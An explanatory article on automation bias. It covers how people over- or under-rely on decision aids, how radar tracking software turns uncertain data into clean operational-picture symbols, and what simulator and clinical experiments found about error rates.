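# Automation bias and human trust in software-generated pictures of uncertain data

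## What is automation bias, and what is a software-generated picture?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or to treat the absence of an alarm as an all-clear, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the term its standard definition in 1996, while researching pilots and cockpit computers. An "aid" here means a decision-support system, which is software that presents, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Examples include navigation apps, spell-checkers, programs that mark suspicious areas on X-rays, and the screens on which air-defence crews watch approaching aircraft.

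Many aids draw a picture. Software collects reports from radars, satellites, radios and people, reconciles them as best it can, and shows the result as clean symbols on a map. The symbols can look just as clean when the reports are sparse, old or contradictory. People who work from such a picture for hours may come to treat it as the situation itself. Most of what researchers know about this comes from human factors, the study of how people perform when they work with machines.

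### A shortcut and two kinds of error

The 1996 definition describes automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb for reaching a decision without working through all the evidence. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, restated the definition and called the result a flawed decision process. The definition concerns how a person decides, whatever the outcome. Someone who accepts an aid's answer unchecked has used the shortcut even if the answer is correct, although an observer will usually notice only when it is wrong.

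Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on an aid's output even though it is wrong and other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app into a street despite a sign that marks it as closed. An error of omission is a failure to notice something because the aid did not point it out, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" where he meant "from" because the spell-checker underlined nothing.

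The driver may never have looked at the sign, or she may have seen it and trusted the app instead. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka treats these as rival explanations of commission errors and tries to distinguish them. The difference matters because a larger sign would help a driver who never looked, but not one who saw the sign and still trusted the app.

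Identifying errors of omission requires a comparison with unaided performance, because people overlook things without computers too. A missed spelling mistake can be blamed on the spell-checker only if the writer would have caught it unaided. This is why Skitka's group tested people on the same events with and without an aid. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe an experienced radar operator who misses a target because the computer failed to highlight it, but who would have found it alone. They also cite Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting on a warning, and reliance, which is doing nothing because no warning came. Undue compliance leads to errors of commission and undue reliance to errors of omission, though "reliance" is also used more broadly to cover both.

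### From the cockpit to the command post

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where pilots had gradually come to rely on instruments instead of the view from the window. Industry and regulators promoted cockpit automation to reduce human error. Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, asked whether it also created new errors. Medical researchers took up the question as hospitals adopted software that advises on diagnosis and treatment. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the evidence with a focus on healthcare. They noted that most research shows better overall performance with such software, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* counts 74 papers in their review and lists bail decisions and the military among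 the other fields of study. In command and control, the direction of forces from headquarters and operations rooms, concern about the bias has recently become part of the debate about AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that the bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

### Complacency, aversion and calibrated reliance

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. It differs from automation bias, which concerns how a person decides rather than how they watch. Suppose an automatic pump controller sticks every few days, and a stuck pump floods the plant. A night operator who checks the controller only once a shift is complacent, even in a week when nothing goes wrong. A radiologist shows automation bias if she examines an image closely, finds a faint suspicious area,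 and lets it pass because the software didn't mark it. She checked thoroughly but gave the missing mark too much weight. Alberdi and colleagues found that software that marks possible cancers on mammograms increased some readers' errors on some cases. Complacency could not explain the effect, which could occur even in readers who said they mistrusted the tool.

Complacency and automation bias are less distinct than these examples suggest. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both, concludes that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to each. According to the review, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Alberdi and colleagues report that there is no general agreement on what complacency is or how to measure it. They cite the psychologist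 Neville Moray's objection that the term blames operators for what is often a fault in the tool. They also cite Wickens and Dixon's interpretation that a busy operator who knows an aid is imperfect may depend on it deliberately, to keep attention free for other work. This can be sensible, depending on how often the aid fails and how serious the consequences are.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an automated aid's advice when following it would have been better. Human-factors writers have an older term for much the same failure, "disuse", which they pair with "misuse", or inappropriate reliance. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of installing them. Any measure that makes people more suspicious of an aid risks moving them from misuse to disuse.

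Calibrated reliance, which means relying on an aid as much as its accuracy in the case at hand justifies, avoids both. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust. They describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that something or someone will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it also depends on other factors, such as workload and self-confidence. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Questionnaires about trust therefore predict only imperfectly what people will do.

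The words "in the case at hand" matter because an average can mislead. Suppose that an aid identifies aircraft correctly 98 times in 100 in quiet airspace and 70 times in 100 in crowded airspace, and that a crew spends half its time in each. If the crew relies on the aid as though it were right 84 times in 100 everywhere, its trust matches the aid's average accuracy, but it relies on the aid too little in quiet airspace and too much in crowded airspace. The crew lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the precision with which a person's trust separates different levels of capability.

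### Why accuracy sets the standard

Goddard and colleagues and Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automation. That definition leaves open how much reliance is right, which only the aid's accuracy can settle. If an aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95 times in 100, a person working alone does so 80 times, and their mistakes are independent, the two will disagree in 23 cases out of 100. The aid is right in 19 of these and the person in 4. Someone who always defers to the aid makes 5 errors, compared with 20 for someone who never does, yet after each of those 5 an investigator could write that the operator followed the machine blindly. If the aid is right only 70 times in 100, the two disagree in 38 cases and the person is right in 24 of them, so always deferring would be a mistake.

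How much checking is justified also depends on the consequences of an error. Where a wrong "hostile" label could lead to the deaths of a planeload of passengers, a check that catches one error in a thousand may be worth the time. An operator also often knows something about the specific case that averages don't include, such as a radio call or a published flight schedule.

Laboratory studies can remove these complications. Skitka's experimenters told participants that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate, so anyone who followed the aid when a gauge contradicted it was clearly wrong. Outside the laboratory, people seldom have an instrument they know is always accurate. To show automation bias after an accident, an investigator must show that the aid was wrong and the operator followed it, what other evidence the operator had, and how much weight that evidence deserved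 given the aid's record.

### The operational picture

An operational picture is a shared display of the location and identity of forces, aircraft or ships. Software assembles it from many sources. Data fusion is the step that combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate.

The radar screen is the most familiar example. On older sets, the operator saw echoes as spots of light and had to judge which were aircraft. A modern air-traffic display shows a "digital target" instead. 123ATC's *Digital Target*, which copies a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) glossary entry, defines this as "a computer-generated symbol representing an aircraft's position". The symbol is based on either an echo from the aircraft's body or a reply from its transponder, a radio that answers queries from the ground. The military form of the query is called identification friend or foe (IFF),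 and the transponder answers it with a code. The software uses these echoes and replies to maintain a track, its running estimate of one object, which it shows as a numbered symbol with a position, a course and an identity.

A command map covers a larger area and combines more kinds of source. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (2012), an instruction to US forces, the air, land, maritime and special-operations commands each send a local picture to their task force's headquarters. Staff there combine the data in a common database, generate one display from it, and forward the result to the command responsible for the whole theatre. JESIP's *Common operating picture*, guidance for Britain's emergency services, similarly describes a common overview of an incident that comes from "assessing and fusing information from multiple sources". For a flood,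 that might be a map showing water levels, closed roads and rescue teams.

The American instruction defines the tactical picture as an "accurate and complete display" of fused data. That is a reasonable aim for the people who maintain the picture, but no actual screen can be relied on to meet it, for reasons given in the same document. Processing and slow networks delay reports and make them less valuable. Where reporting is not automatic, staff may enter only the most significant items, so an empty patch of map can mean that nobody entered anything. The instruction also defines a track as "a single entity" on the picture, such as an aircraft or a ship. This wording equates the track with the aircraft, while the engineer who writes the software regards it as an estimate of the aircraft.

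*Proposing a Common Operational Picture for Joint Operational Practitioners*, a guide by Canadian army officer Duncan, is more careful. It calls the picture "merely an artifact" until its users bring their own understanding to it, and advises staff to note the method behind each standard assessment in it.

### Three things a user may trust

A person who trusts such a display may be trusting the sensor data, the software's interpretation of that data, or their own reading of the screen, and any one of these can be wrong even when the other two are right.

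The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) describes some of the ways sensor data can mislead before they reach the tracking software. Chaff, the thin metal strips that aircraft drop to reflect radar energy, produces large targets on the display. When a real aircraft moves towards or away from the antenna at certain speeds, known as blind speeds, the circuits that pick out moving targets weaken or remove its echo. In a newer system, ADS-B, each aircraft broadcasts its own satellite-derived position, so the display is only as good as the equipment on board.

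The software's interpretation can be wrong even when every sensor works. It may join echoes from two aircraft into one track, or attach a correct transponder code to the wrong symbol. Users have few ways to notice such errors. Mosier observes that aids often present only what their designers considered necessary, and that designers trying to make displays easy to use have often hidden the data a person would need to retrace the system's steps.

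People can also misread a display that is correct. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, its crew had entered "–33" on a cockpit panel. In one autopilot mode, this meant a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, and in another, a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The crew appear to have intended the angle but flown the rate. Experience does not remove the problem, and Mosier thinks it can make the problem worse, because experienced people tend to see what they expect. In simulator studies she describes, pilots justified shutting down an engine by recalling signs of fire that the display had never shown.

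Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions rather than those of the system as a whole. Someone whose trust has low functional specificity trusts everything on a radar screen equally, even though the radar's record of never missing an aircraft is no reason to believe the identity label beside the symbol.

### When the display stops being an estimate

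The central question about these pictures is when a person stops treating the display as an estimate. Mosier's paper offers a way to think about this by distinguishing correspondence, the match between a judgement and the world, from coherence, the agreement of the judgement's parts with one another. A pilot who judges the distance to a runway by eye is aiming directly for correspondence. In cloud, the pilot cannot judge by eye and instead checks that altitude, course and flight mode are consistent. Mosier defends this as the right strategy in a modern cockpit, where the instruments are so reliable that a fully consistent set of readings is almost certain to be accurate.

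The same strategy is harder to justify with an operational picture. It shows other people's aircraft and ships, whose crews may be trying to deceive the sensors. The software may also have smoothed away inconsistencies that would have alerted a careful reader, so the symbols may agree with one another because of the processing.

Users' behaviour is better evidence of whether they treat the display as an estimate than what they say about it, since the mammogram readers show that people can mistrust a tool and still rely on it. Users who treat the display as an estimate ask how old a report is, look for a source that does not feed the same display, and require more evidence before acting when the data are thin. If the data get worse and their behaviour does not change, they are treating the display as the situation itself rather than an estimate of it.

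## How does software turn uncertain data into one clean picture?

A tracking program turns noisy measurements into a symbol on a screen. It works in stages, most of which replace a range of possibilities with a single value. *Target Tracking Le 3* (Hendeby and Karlsson, 2019), a set of lecture slides from Linköping University in Sweden, lists the stages as sensor, detection, gating, association, track logic and presentation. Military systems add identification. The example here is an aircraft flying towards an air-defence radar. The aircraft's echo has to pass through every stage before the crew sees a symbol.

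### From echo to contact

A radar receiver constantly picks up noise, and an aircraft's echo adds to it. To separate the two, the software measures the returned power for each small interval of range, called a cell, and compares it with a threshold. Power above the threshold becomes a contact, and the software discards the rest. *Introduction to Radar Systems* (ODonnell, 2002), a course from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes two probabilities that depend on this threshold. The probability of false alarm is the chance that noise alone exceeds it, and the probability of detection is the chance that noise plus a real echo does. A higher threshold lowers both, so designers have to balance false contacts against missed aircraft. If a radar checks a million cells in each sweep, a false-alarm probability of one in a million still produces about one false contact per sweep.

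Because noise varies from place to place, many radars adjust the threshold to local conditions. The software averages the power in neighbouring cells and requires the cell under test to exceed that average by a set margin. ODonnell notes that a second aircraft nearby can raise the average and suppress detection of the first, and that the sharp edge of a rain cloud can cause a burst of false alarms. A simple detector outputs only whether an echo crossed the threshold, so the next stage cannot distinguish an echo that barely crossed it from one that crossed it easily.

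The tracking software could help the detector because it predicts where each aircraft should appear next. A faint echo at that spot is more likely to be an aircraft than an equally faint echo elsewhere. Yet Willett, Niu and Bar-Shalom (2001) observed in *Integration of Bayes Detection with Target Tracking* that in standard designs, information flows only from detector to tracker. The detector therefore discards some faint echoes that the tracker could have used.

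### The predicted position and the gate

Suppose the antenna turns once every 10 seconds and the aircraft was last flying at 250 metres a second. The software moves its estimate 2.5 km along the aircraft's course. It also increases its measure of uncertainty, because the pilot may have turned. A hard turn, with a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, would put the aircraft about 1 km from the predicted position after 10 seconds (½ × 20 × 10² = 1,000 metres).

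The measure of uncertainty is a covariance matrix, a table of numbers that shows how large the error is likely to be in each direction and how strongly errors in different directions are correlated. The Kalman filter, a standard method for updating such estimates, reduces everything about the track to one best estimate and one covariance. In effect, it assumes a single bell-shaped hump of probability. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on Stanford University courses, that this assumption reduces the amount of calculation but works badly when the object could be in any of several separate places.

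When new contacts arrive, the software compares each one with the prediction. Engineers call the gap between the two the innovation, written here as ν. *BASE* (2023), a paper on tracking many objects at once, treats the gap as a random error with an average of zero and a covariance S. This covariance combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the measurement. From these two quantities, the software can calculate a squared statistical distance:

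d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

The formula measures the gap in units of expected error instead of kilometres. (νᵀ is ν written as a row, and S⁻¹ is the inverse of S.) If the errors on the two axes are independent, you get d² by squaring the gap on each axis, dividing it by the square of the standard error on that axis, and adding the results. If the standard error is 0.5 km, a gap of 2 km along one axis gives a d² of 16, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the standard error is 2 km, the same gap gives a d² of 1 and is unremarkable.

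The software then applies a gate, keeping a contact as a candidate for the track only if d² is below a set limit. Bailey, Upcroft and Durrant-Whyte (2006), in *Validation Gating for Non-Linear Non-Gaussian Target Tracking*, explain that gates remove very unlikely pairings so that a method that needs more computation has to handle only the rest. On two axes with bell-shaped errors, a limit of 9.2 lets through 99% of correct contacts, and the tracker treats the other 1% as noise or as new aircraft. The 99% figure depends on S being right. If a pilot turns harder than the software's model of motion allows for, the aircraft's echo is more likely to fall outside the gate.

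### Two contacts, one symbol

Now suppose two contacts appear near the predicted position. The standard error is 1 km on each axis. Nearly all of it comes from the prediction, because this radar measures position to within about 100 metres. Contact A lies 1.0 km east and 0.5 km north of the predicted position. Contact B lies 1.2 km west of it.

- For A, d² = 1.0² + 0.5² = 1.25.
- For B, d² = 1.2² + 0² = 1.44.

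Both contacts are well inside the gate. Suppose that exactly one of them is the tracked aircraft, and that the two were equally likely beforehand. With bell-shaped errors, the likelihood of each gap is proportional to e^(−d²/2), which is 0.535 for A and 0.487 for B. The probability that A is the tracked aircraft is therefore 0.535 / (0.535 + 0.487), or about 52%.

A nearest-neighbour tracker assigns the closest contact, here A, to the track. It leaves B out of the update and draws one solid symbol at A. The symbol would look the same if A had matched the prediction perfectly and B had never appeared. There is a 48% probability that B is the tracked aircraft, in which case the symbol is about 2.3 km from it.

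A user who looked up the numbers behind the symbol would get no warning, because the filter updates its covariance as though the assignment were certain. The track's standard error falls from 1 km to about 100 metres, the precision of the radar. Orguner, in *Target Tracking*, a lecture from Middle East Technical University in Ankara, says that engineers who use a nearest-neighbour method generally have to enlarge these covariances to account for the uncertainty the method ignores. Otherwise one mistake can lead to another, because the next prediction starts from A, the gate around it is narrower, and the real aircraft is more likely to fall outside.

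### How trackers keep the alternative alive

Probabilistic data association uses all the contacts that might belong to a track instead of choosing one. In the version for several objects, the software updates a track with a sum of these contacts, each weighted by its probability (*State Estimation*, 2026). *The probabilistic data association filter* (Bar-Shalom, Daum and Huang, 2009) calls this a soft decision, in contrast to the hard decision of picking the single best hypothesis.

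In the example, the weighted average of A and B lies 0.05 km west and 0.26 km north of the predicted position. The east-west standard error is about 1.1 km, roughly eleven times the nearest-neighbour tracker's figure, so it now reflects the doubt. But the symbol is more than a kilometre from either contact, in a place where the radar detected nothing. Gammelli and colleagues describe this weakness of a single hump. Orguner adds that the method can pull the tracks of neighbouring aircraft together, and advises against using its standard form for closely spaced targets.

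Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps A and B as separate possibilities and waits for more data. Orguner traces the first structured version to Donald Reid in 1979, and *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (2019) reviews its later development and its use in surveillance. Suppose the next sweep brings a contact that fits the track through A badly (d² = 6) and the track through B well (d² = 0.5). If the standard errors are the same for both, the probability of B rises from 48% to about 93%, and the software can correct the track, which a nearest-neighbour tracker can't do because it has kept only one version.

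The alternatives multiply quickly. Ten independent ambiguities of this kind produce 1,024 combinations, so software has to prune them. Orguner lists several rules for this, such as deleting any hypothesis with a probability below 0.001, or keeping the most probable ones until they add up to 99%. Another rule treats any ambiguity as resolved after a set number of sweeps, and Orguner suggests at least five. With a 10-second sweep, the software could drop the losing version of events after 50 seconds. These rules keep the amount of computation manageable, but they will occasionally delete the true version.

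### What reaches the screen

Even when a tracker keeps several hypotheses, the user usually sees only one. According to Orguner, the simplest method is to display the most probable hypothesis, but the result can be "a little jumpy" because the leading hypothesis changes erratically. In the example, the symbol would jump across the screen when B became more probable than A. Orguner also mentions displays that show a group of conflicting tracks with its average position, covariance and expected number of targets.

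Blackman and Dempster, engineers at the American radar manufacturer Hughes Aircraft, patented a way to get a steadier picture. In *Method and apparatus for continuous time representation of multiple hypothesis tracking data*, they say that the direct output of a multiple hypothesis tracker may be difficult to interpret on a display. Their system adds up the probabilities of the tracks in a conflicting group to estimate the number of objects, rounds the total to a whole number, and shows that many "primary" tracks. It picks the most probable track first, then compatible ones with a probability above 0.5. If there are too few, it fills the remaining places with the most probable tracks left. A track can therefore appear on the screen even when the software estimates that it is probably false. The other tracks stay in memory, and some go to a central computer that combines data from several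 sensors.

The same system gives each displayed aircraft a permanent number, even as the tracks behind it split, merge and change. In the patent's worked example, nine of ten primary tracks had changed their internal number since the previous sweep. The software matches old tracks to new ones by descent when possible and otherwise by closeness. Users need this continuity because they couldn't follow a picture whose numbers changed every few seconds. But the constant number is partly an inference, and crews depend on it when they talk about an aircraft. Confusion over a track number was among the problems on the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

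Many trackers give the display designer no alternatives to show. *Efficient Data Association and Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Object Tracking* (2020) reports that few methods represent uncertainty about assignments explicitly, and fewer still make it available for later tasks. In those systems, the tracker would have to retain the uncertainty before any display could show it.

### From a probability to an identity

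A radar echo shows that something is there. To decide what it is, software and operators use other evidence, such as the reply to an IFF query, the aircraft's speed and height, or a flight plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2003), an instruction to US forces, lists seven categories for tracks: friend, assumed friend, neutral, suspect, hostile, unknown and pending. "Suspect" and "assumed friend" convey some doubt, but each category covers a range of probabilities.

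Suppose a system labels an aircraft hostile when the probability that it is hostile passes 0.6. Aircraft at 0.62 and 0.99 then get the same symbol. Out of 100 aircraft like the first, about 38 would not be hostile, compared with one out of 100 like the second. An aircraft at 0.59 gets a different symbol from the one at 0.62, although the evidence about them is almost the same.

A probability of 0.62 can come from ordinary evidence. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 aircraft in an area are hostile, and 98 of those fail to answer an IFF query. Of the other 900, 60 also fail to answer, perhaps because of a faulty transponder. A silent aircraft is then hostile in 98 cases out of 158, or 62%. In a second area, where only 10 in 1,000 were hostile and the rates of silence were the same, the figure would be about 13%. A rule that labelled every silent aircraft hostile would produce the same symbol in both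 areas.

The software also attaches the label to the track, not to the aircraft. If the track in the earlier example was already marked hostile, the label moves to A with the symbol. If B is the hostile aircraft, A now carries B's label, even if all the evidence for the original identification was sound.

### Old reports and current symbols

A symbol can keep moving after the data stop. In Blackman and Dempster's system, the software extrapolates a displayed track when no new primary track supports it, and typically deletes it after four missed sweeps in a row. With the 10-second sweep used above, the symbol could travel 7.5 km over three missed sweeps on the assumption that the aircraft had held its course.

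On a command map, the delays can be much longer. The 2003 instruction sets desired limits on how old track information can be, and these limits depend on the kind of object and its identity.

| | Friend | Unknown | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Surface ships | 15 minutes | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Submarines | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Conventional land forces | 4 hours | 2 hours | 24 hours |

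A ship steaming at 20 knots covers 480 nautical miles, or almost 900 km, in 24 hours, so a hostile ship's symbol could meet the standard and still be that far from the ship. The instruction also allows older tracks in special situations and calls for "extreme caution" in deleting any. Enemy ships do not report their own positions, so a strict limit would remove many of them from the map, and a commander is better off with a submarine's position from yesterday than with none.

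Old positions become a problem when they look like current ones. The operational picture also draws on intelligence databases, which hold records of enemy units and sites. Suppose analysts last confirmed one missile battery in the spring, and a drone photographed another this morning. If the map uses the same symbol for both, a user has to open the records to learn the difference. The instruction makes people responsible for this problem by requiring track managers and operators to understand the "time value" of the data and explain it to commanders. That works only if someone remembers to explain it when the commander is about to decide.

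Summers, Jones and Flo (2005), in *Increasing Situational Awareness by Visualizing Uncertainty*, proposed putting more of this information on the map. Operators could attach a collection time and a confidence value to any icon. If a later report found no sign of a unit in its old position, an operator could move it from the map to a "lost contact" list. An overlay, still unfinished, would mark areas where nobody was collecting data. Two of the three worked for the company developing the software. They reported no tests with users, so the paper does not establish that their remedies worked, but it is good evidence that designers had recognised the problem by 2005.

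### How the errors build up

Even if each stage is fairly reliable, the final symbol may be much less so, and someone who checks the stages one at a time could miss this. Suppose a correct symbol requires five things: a real echo, a sound prediction, the right assignment, the right identity and a position that is still current. If each is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

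Real errors are seldom independent. A thunderstorm may cause both false contacts and wrong assignments, so the failures fall on the same symbols and more of the others are entirely right. If each of five stages is 90% accurate, the share of fully correct symbols can range from 50% to 90%, depending on how the errors overlap. Later sweeps also correct some early mistakes, as the multiple-hypothesis example showed. But combining sources helps less than it seems to if two of them repeat the same original report.

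A whole picture is less likely to be right than any one symbol in it. If each of 20 symbols is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. A commander planning a route past 20 enemy positions needs the 36% figure, which no symbol on the map shows.

### The aim of a true picture

The US Joint Staff's *C4I for the Warrior* (1992) set out a plan for a worldwide network of command, control, communications, computers and intelligence. In it, Vice Admiral Richard Macke said the person fighting needed "a fused, real time, true representation of the Warrior's battlespace". The military created the Global Command and Control System to help achieve this, according to Hager's *Current and Future Efforts to Vary the Level of Detail* (1997), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Hager found that each service still kept its own displays and databases.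 The data were combined only at the level of the senior regional commanders, and the combined version did not go back to lower levels unless someone set up a direct link, so two officers could see different things on a supposedly common picture.

Official documents also promised less uncertainty. NRaD, a US Navy laboratory, described its vision as "reducing the fog of war" for commanders while increasing it for the enemy. The 2003 instruction lists reduced operational uncertainty first among the benefits of a properly managed picture. Reduced uncertainty could describe the result of a second radar establishing whether the tracked aircraft was A or B. It could also describe what happens when the software omits B from the screen, although the uncertainty then remains and the commander is only less aware of it.

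Still, the planners had good reasons to want a simple picture. In his foreword to the 1992 plan, General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the automated message network had carried nearly 2 million packets of information a day at the height of the Gulf War. According to the plan, people busy fighting want only the specific information they need. The plan defined fusion as producing a summary that is more concise and more useful than the separate reports, and just as timely.

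A commander cannot read covariances in a fight because there are too many numbers. The covariance of a single track's position and speed in three dimensions contains 21 different numbers, so a screen with 50 tracks would need 1,050, all changing with every sweep. Summers and colleagues wanted to show more uncertainty, but warned that a cluttered display can reduce a commander's grasp of the situation by hiding relevant information. Much of the detail that software omits also makes no difference. If A and B are both friendly transports on the same route, nobody needs to know that the software calculated only a 52% chance that it had told them apart correctly.

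The same 52% matters a great deal if the crew is about to fire at the track. A simplified picture works well as long as the missing details would not change what its users do, but the software usually picks one symbol before anyone has decided how to use it. A tracker that kept the alternative in memory could show B again when an operator selected the track as a target, which a nearest-neighbour tracker could not do once it had discarded B.

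## How often do people follow an automated aid when it is wrong?

Experiments have given very different answers. People followed a wrong aid in about 4% of the cases counted in one study and 87% in another. The gap comes partly from differences between the tasks and partly from how researchers count. Some count every case in which a person agreed with wrong advice, even if that person would have made the same mistake alone. Others count only cases in which someone gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The total they divide by also varies and sometimes includes cases in which the advice was right.

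### The flight simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. A gauge stayed in the red for only 10 seconds, so anyone who looked away for longer could miss it.

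Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six make it 59%.) Both groups had the same gauges and map, so the extra errors of omission came from having the aid.

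Errors of commission were more common. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although they knew that the gauges and map were always right. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who made more errors tended to believe that following the aid made them more accurate and relieved them of responsibility for watching the gauges and map.

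Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as a cause for alarm about modern cockpit design, but the aided students did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The unaided students saw the same events without any instruction, and their figures for the wrong-instruction events were calculated by subtraction from Skitka's totals.

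| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| No announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on those where it failed. If the aid had failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12, and the students had behaved the same way, it would have had no net benefit. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which an operations room could not do.

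### Pilots, crews and accountability

Students have little to lose in a simulator and no professional habits to protect them. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers published a simulator study of pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Like the students, the pilots had opportunities to make both kinds of error. When they later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Some, for example, recalled signs of fire after a false engine-fire alarm. This suggests that an honest pilot can report a check that never happened, which matters because accident investigators rely heavily on what survivors say they checked.

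The error rates for pilots are less certain than those for students. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), reports rates of 55% for omissions and 0% for commissions in a 1997 aviation study by Mosier's group. The 0% is hard to reconcile with pilots shutting down an engine because of a false alarm. The 55% is more plausible and suggests that professional experience offers limited protection against omissions.

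Mosier and her colleagues also tested whether accountability made pilots more careful. Telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

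Results outside the cockpit are mixed too. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, cite a flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. In their own experiment, participants chose job applicants with the help of AI. According to Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, emphasising responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly these participants checked the AI's recommendations, but telling them about its possible errors did. Perhaps people who already feel responsible benefit more from knowing what might go wrong than from being reminded of their responsibility.

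Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in an experiment by Skitka's group. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and the pairs did no better than the students who flew alone. If two people each miss 31% of events and their lapses are independent, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more than that, so their lapses probably coincided. Both students may have been waiting for the same announcement. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties, and a second person with nothing else to do might have helped more.

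The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students told that they could check the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average. Students told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. A third group learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to prevent them, and followed 2.59, or 43%. This training did not reduce omissions. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect on either kind of error.

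### Did they look at the gauges?

These experiments could not show whether people overlooked the contradicting gauge or saw it but trusted the aid. Skitka therefore gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. She based it on a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani. In that experiment, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one.

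The students read how reliable each source was before every choice. For example, the computer might be right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students chose it. They also showed no general preference for the computer in scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came from a failure to check, since people weighed both sources sensibly when they had them in front of them.

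That conclusion is reasonable for her task, but it may not hold elsewhere. The students had percentages for both sources, which real displays seldom provide, and they had nothing else to attend to. In later laboratory studies, some people did look at contradicting information but then discounted it or failed to take it in.

Students in the car and power-plant scenarios also tended to follow whichever source called for action, even when it was the less reliable one, which suggests another cause of commission errors. They were more willing to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, and more willing to shut down the reactor when doing nothing might expose the public to radiation. In the flight simulator, the aid usually called for action, while the gauge readings indicated that people should do nothing or something else. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect a preference for action that would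 have been just as strong if a person had given the wrong instruction.

### The 26% figure

The most cited pooled estimate, from a review by Goddard and colleagues, is that wrong advice raises the risk of an error by 26%. It rests on only four of the review's 74 studies, and Goddard's thesis gives the counts. In three of the four, led by Hillson, Tsai and Southern, doctors interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In the fourth, led by Sowan, nurses looked for mistakes in orders for children's drug infusions.

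| Study | Errors with wrong computer output | Errors without computer output |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson (1995) | 55 of 63 | 40 of 57 |
| Tsai (2003) | 93 of 180 | 78 of 180 |
| Sowan (2006) | 38 of 72 | 29 of 72 |
| Southern (2009) | 45 of 112 | 25 of 98 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

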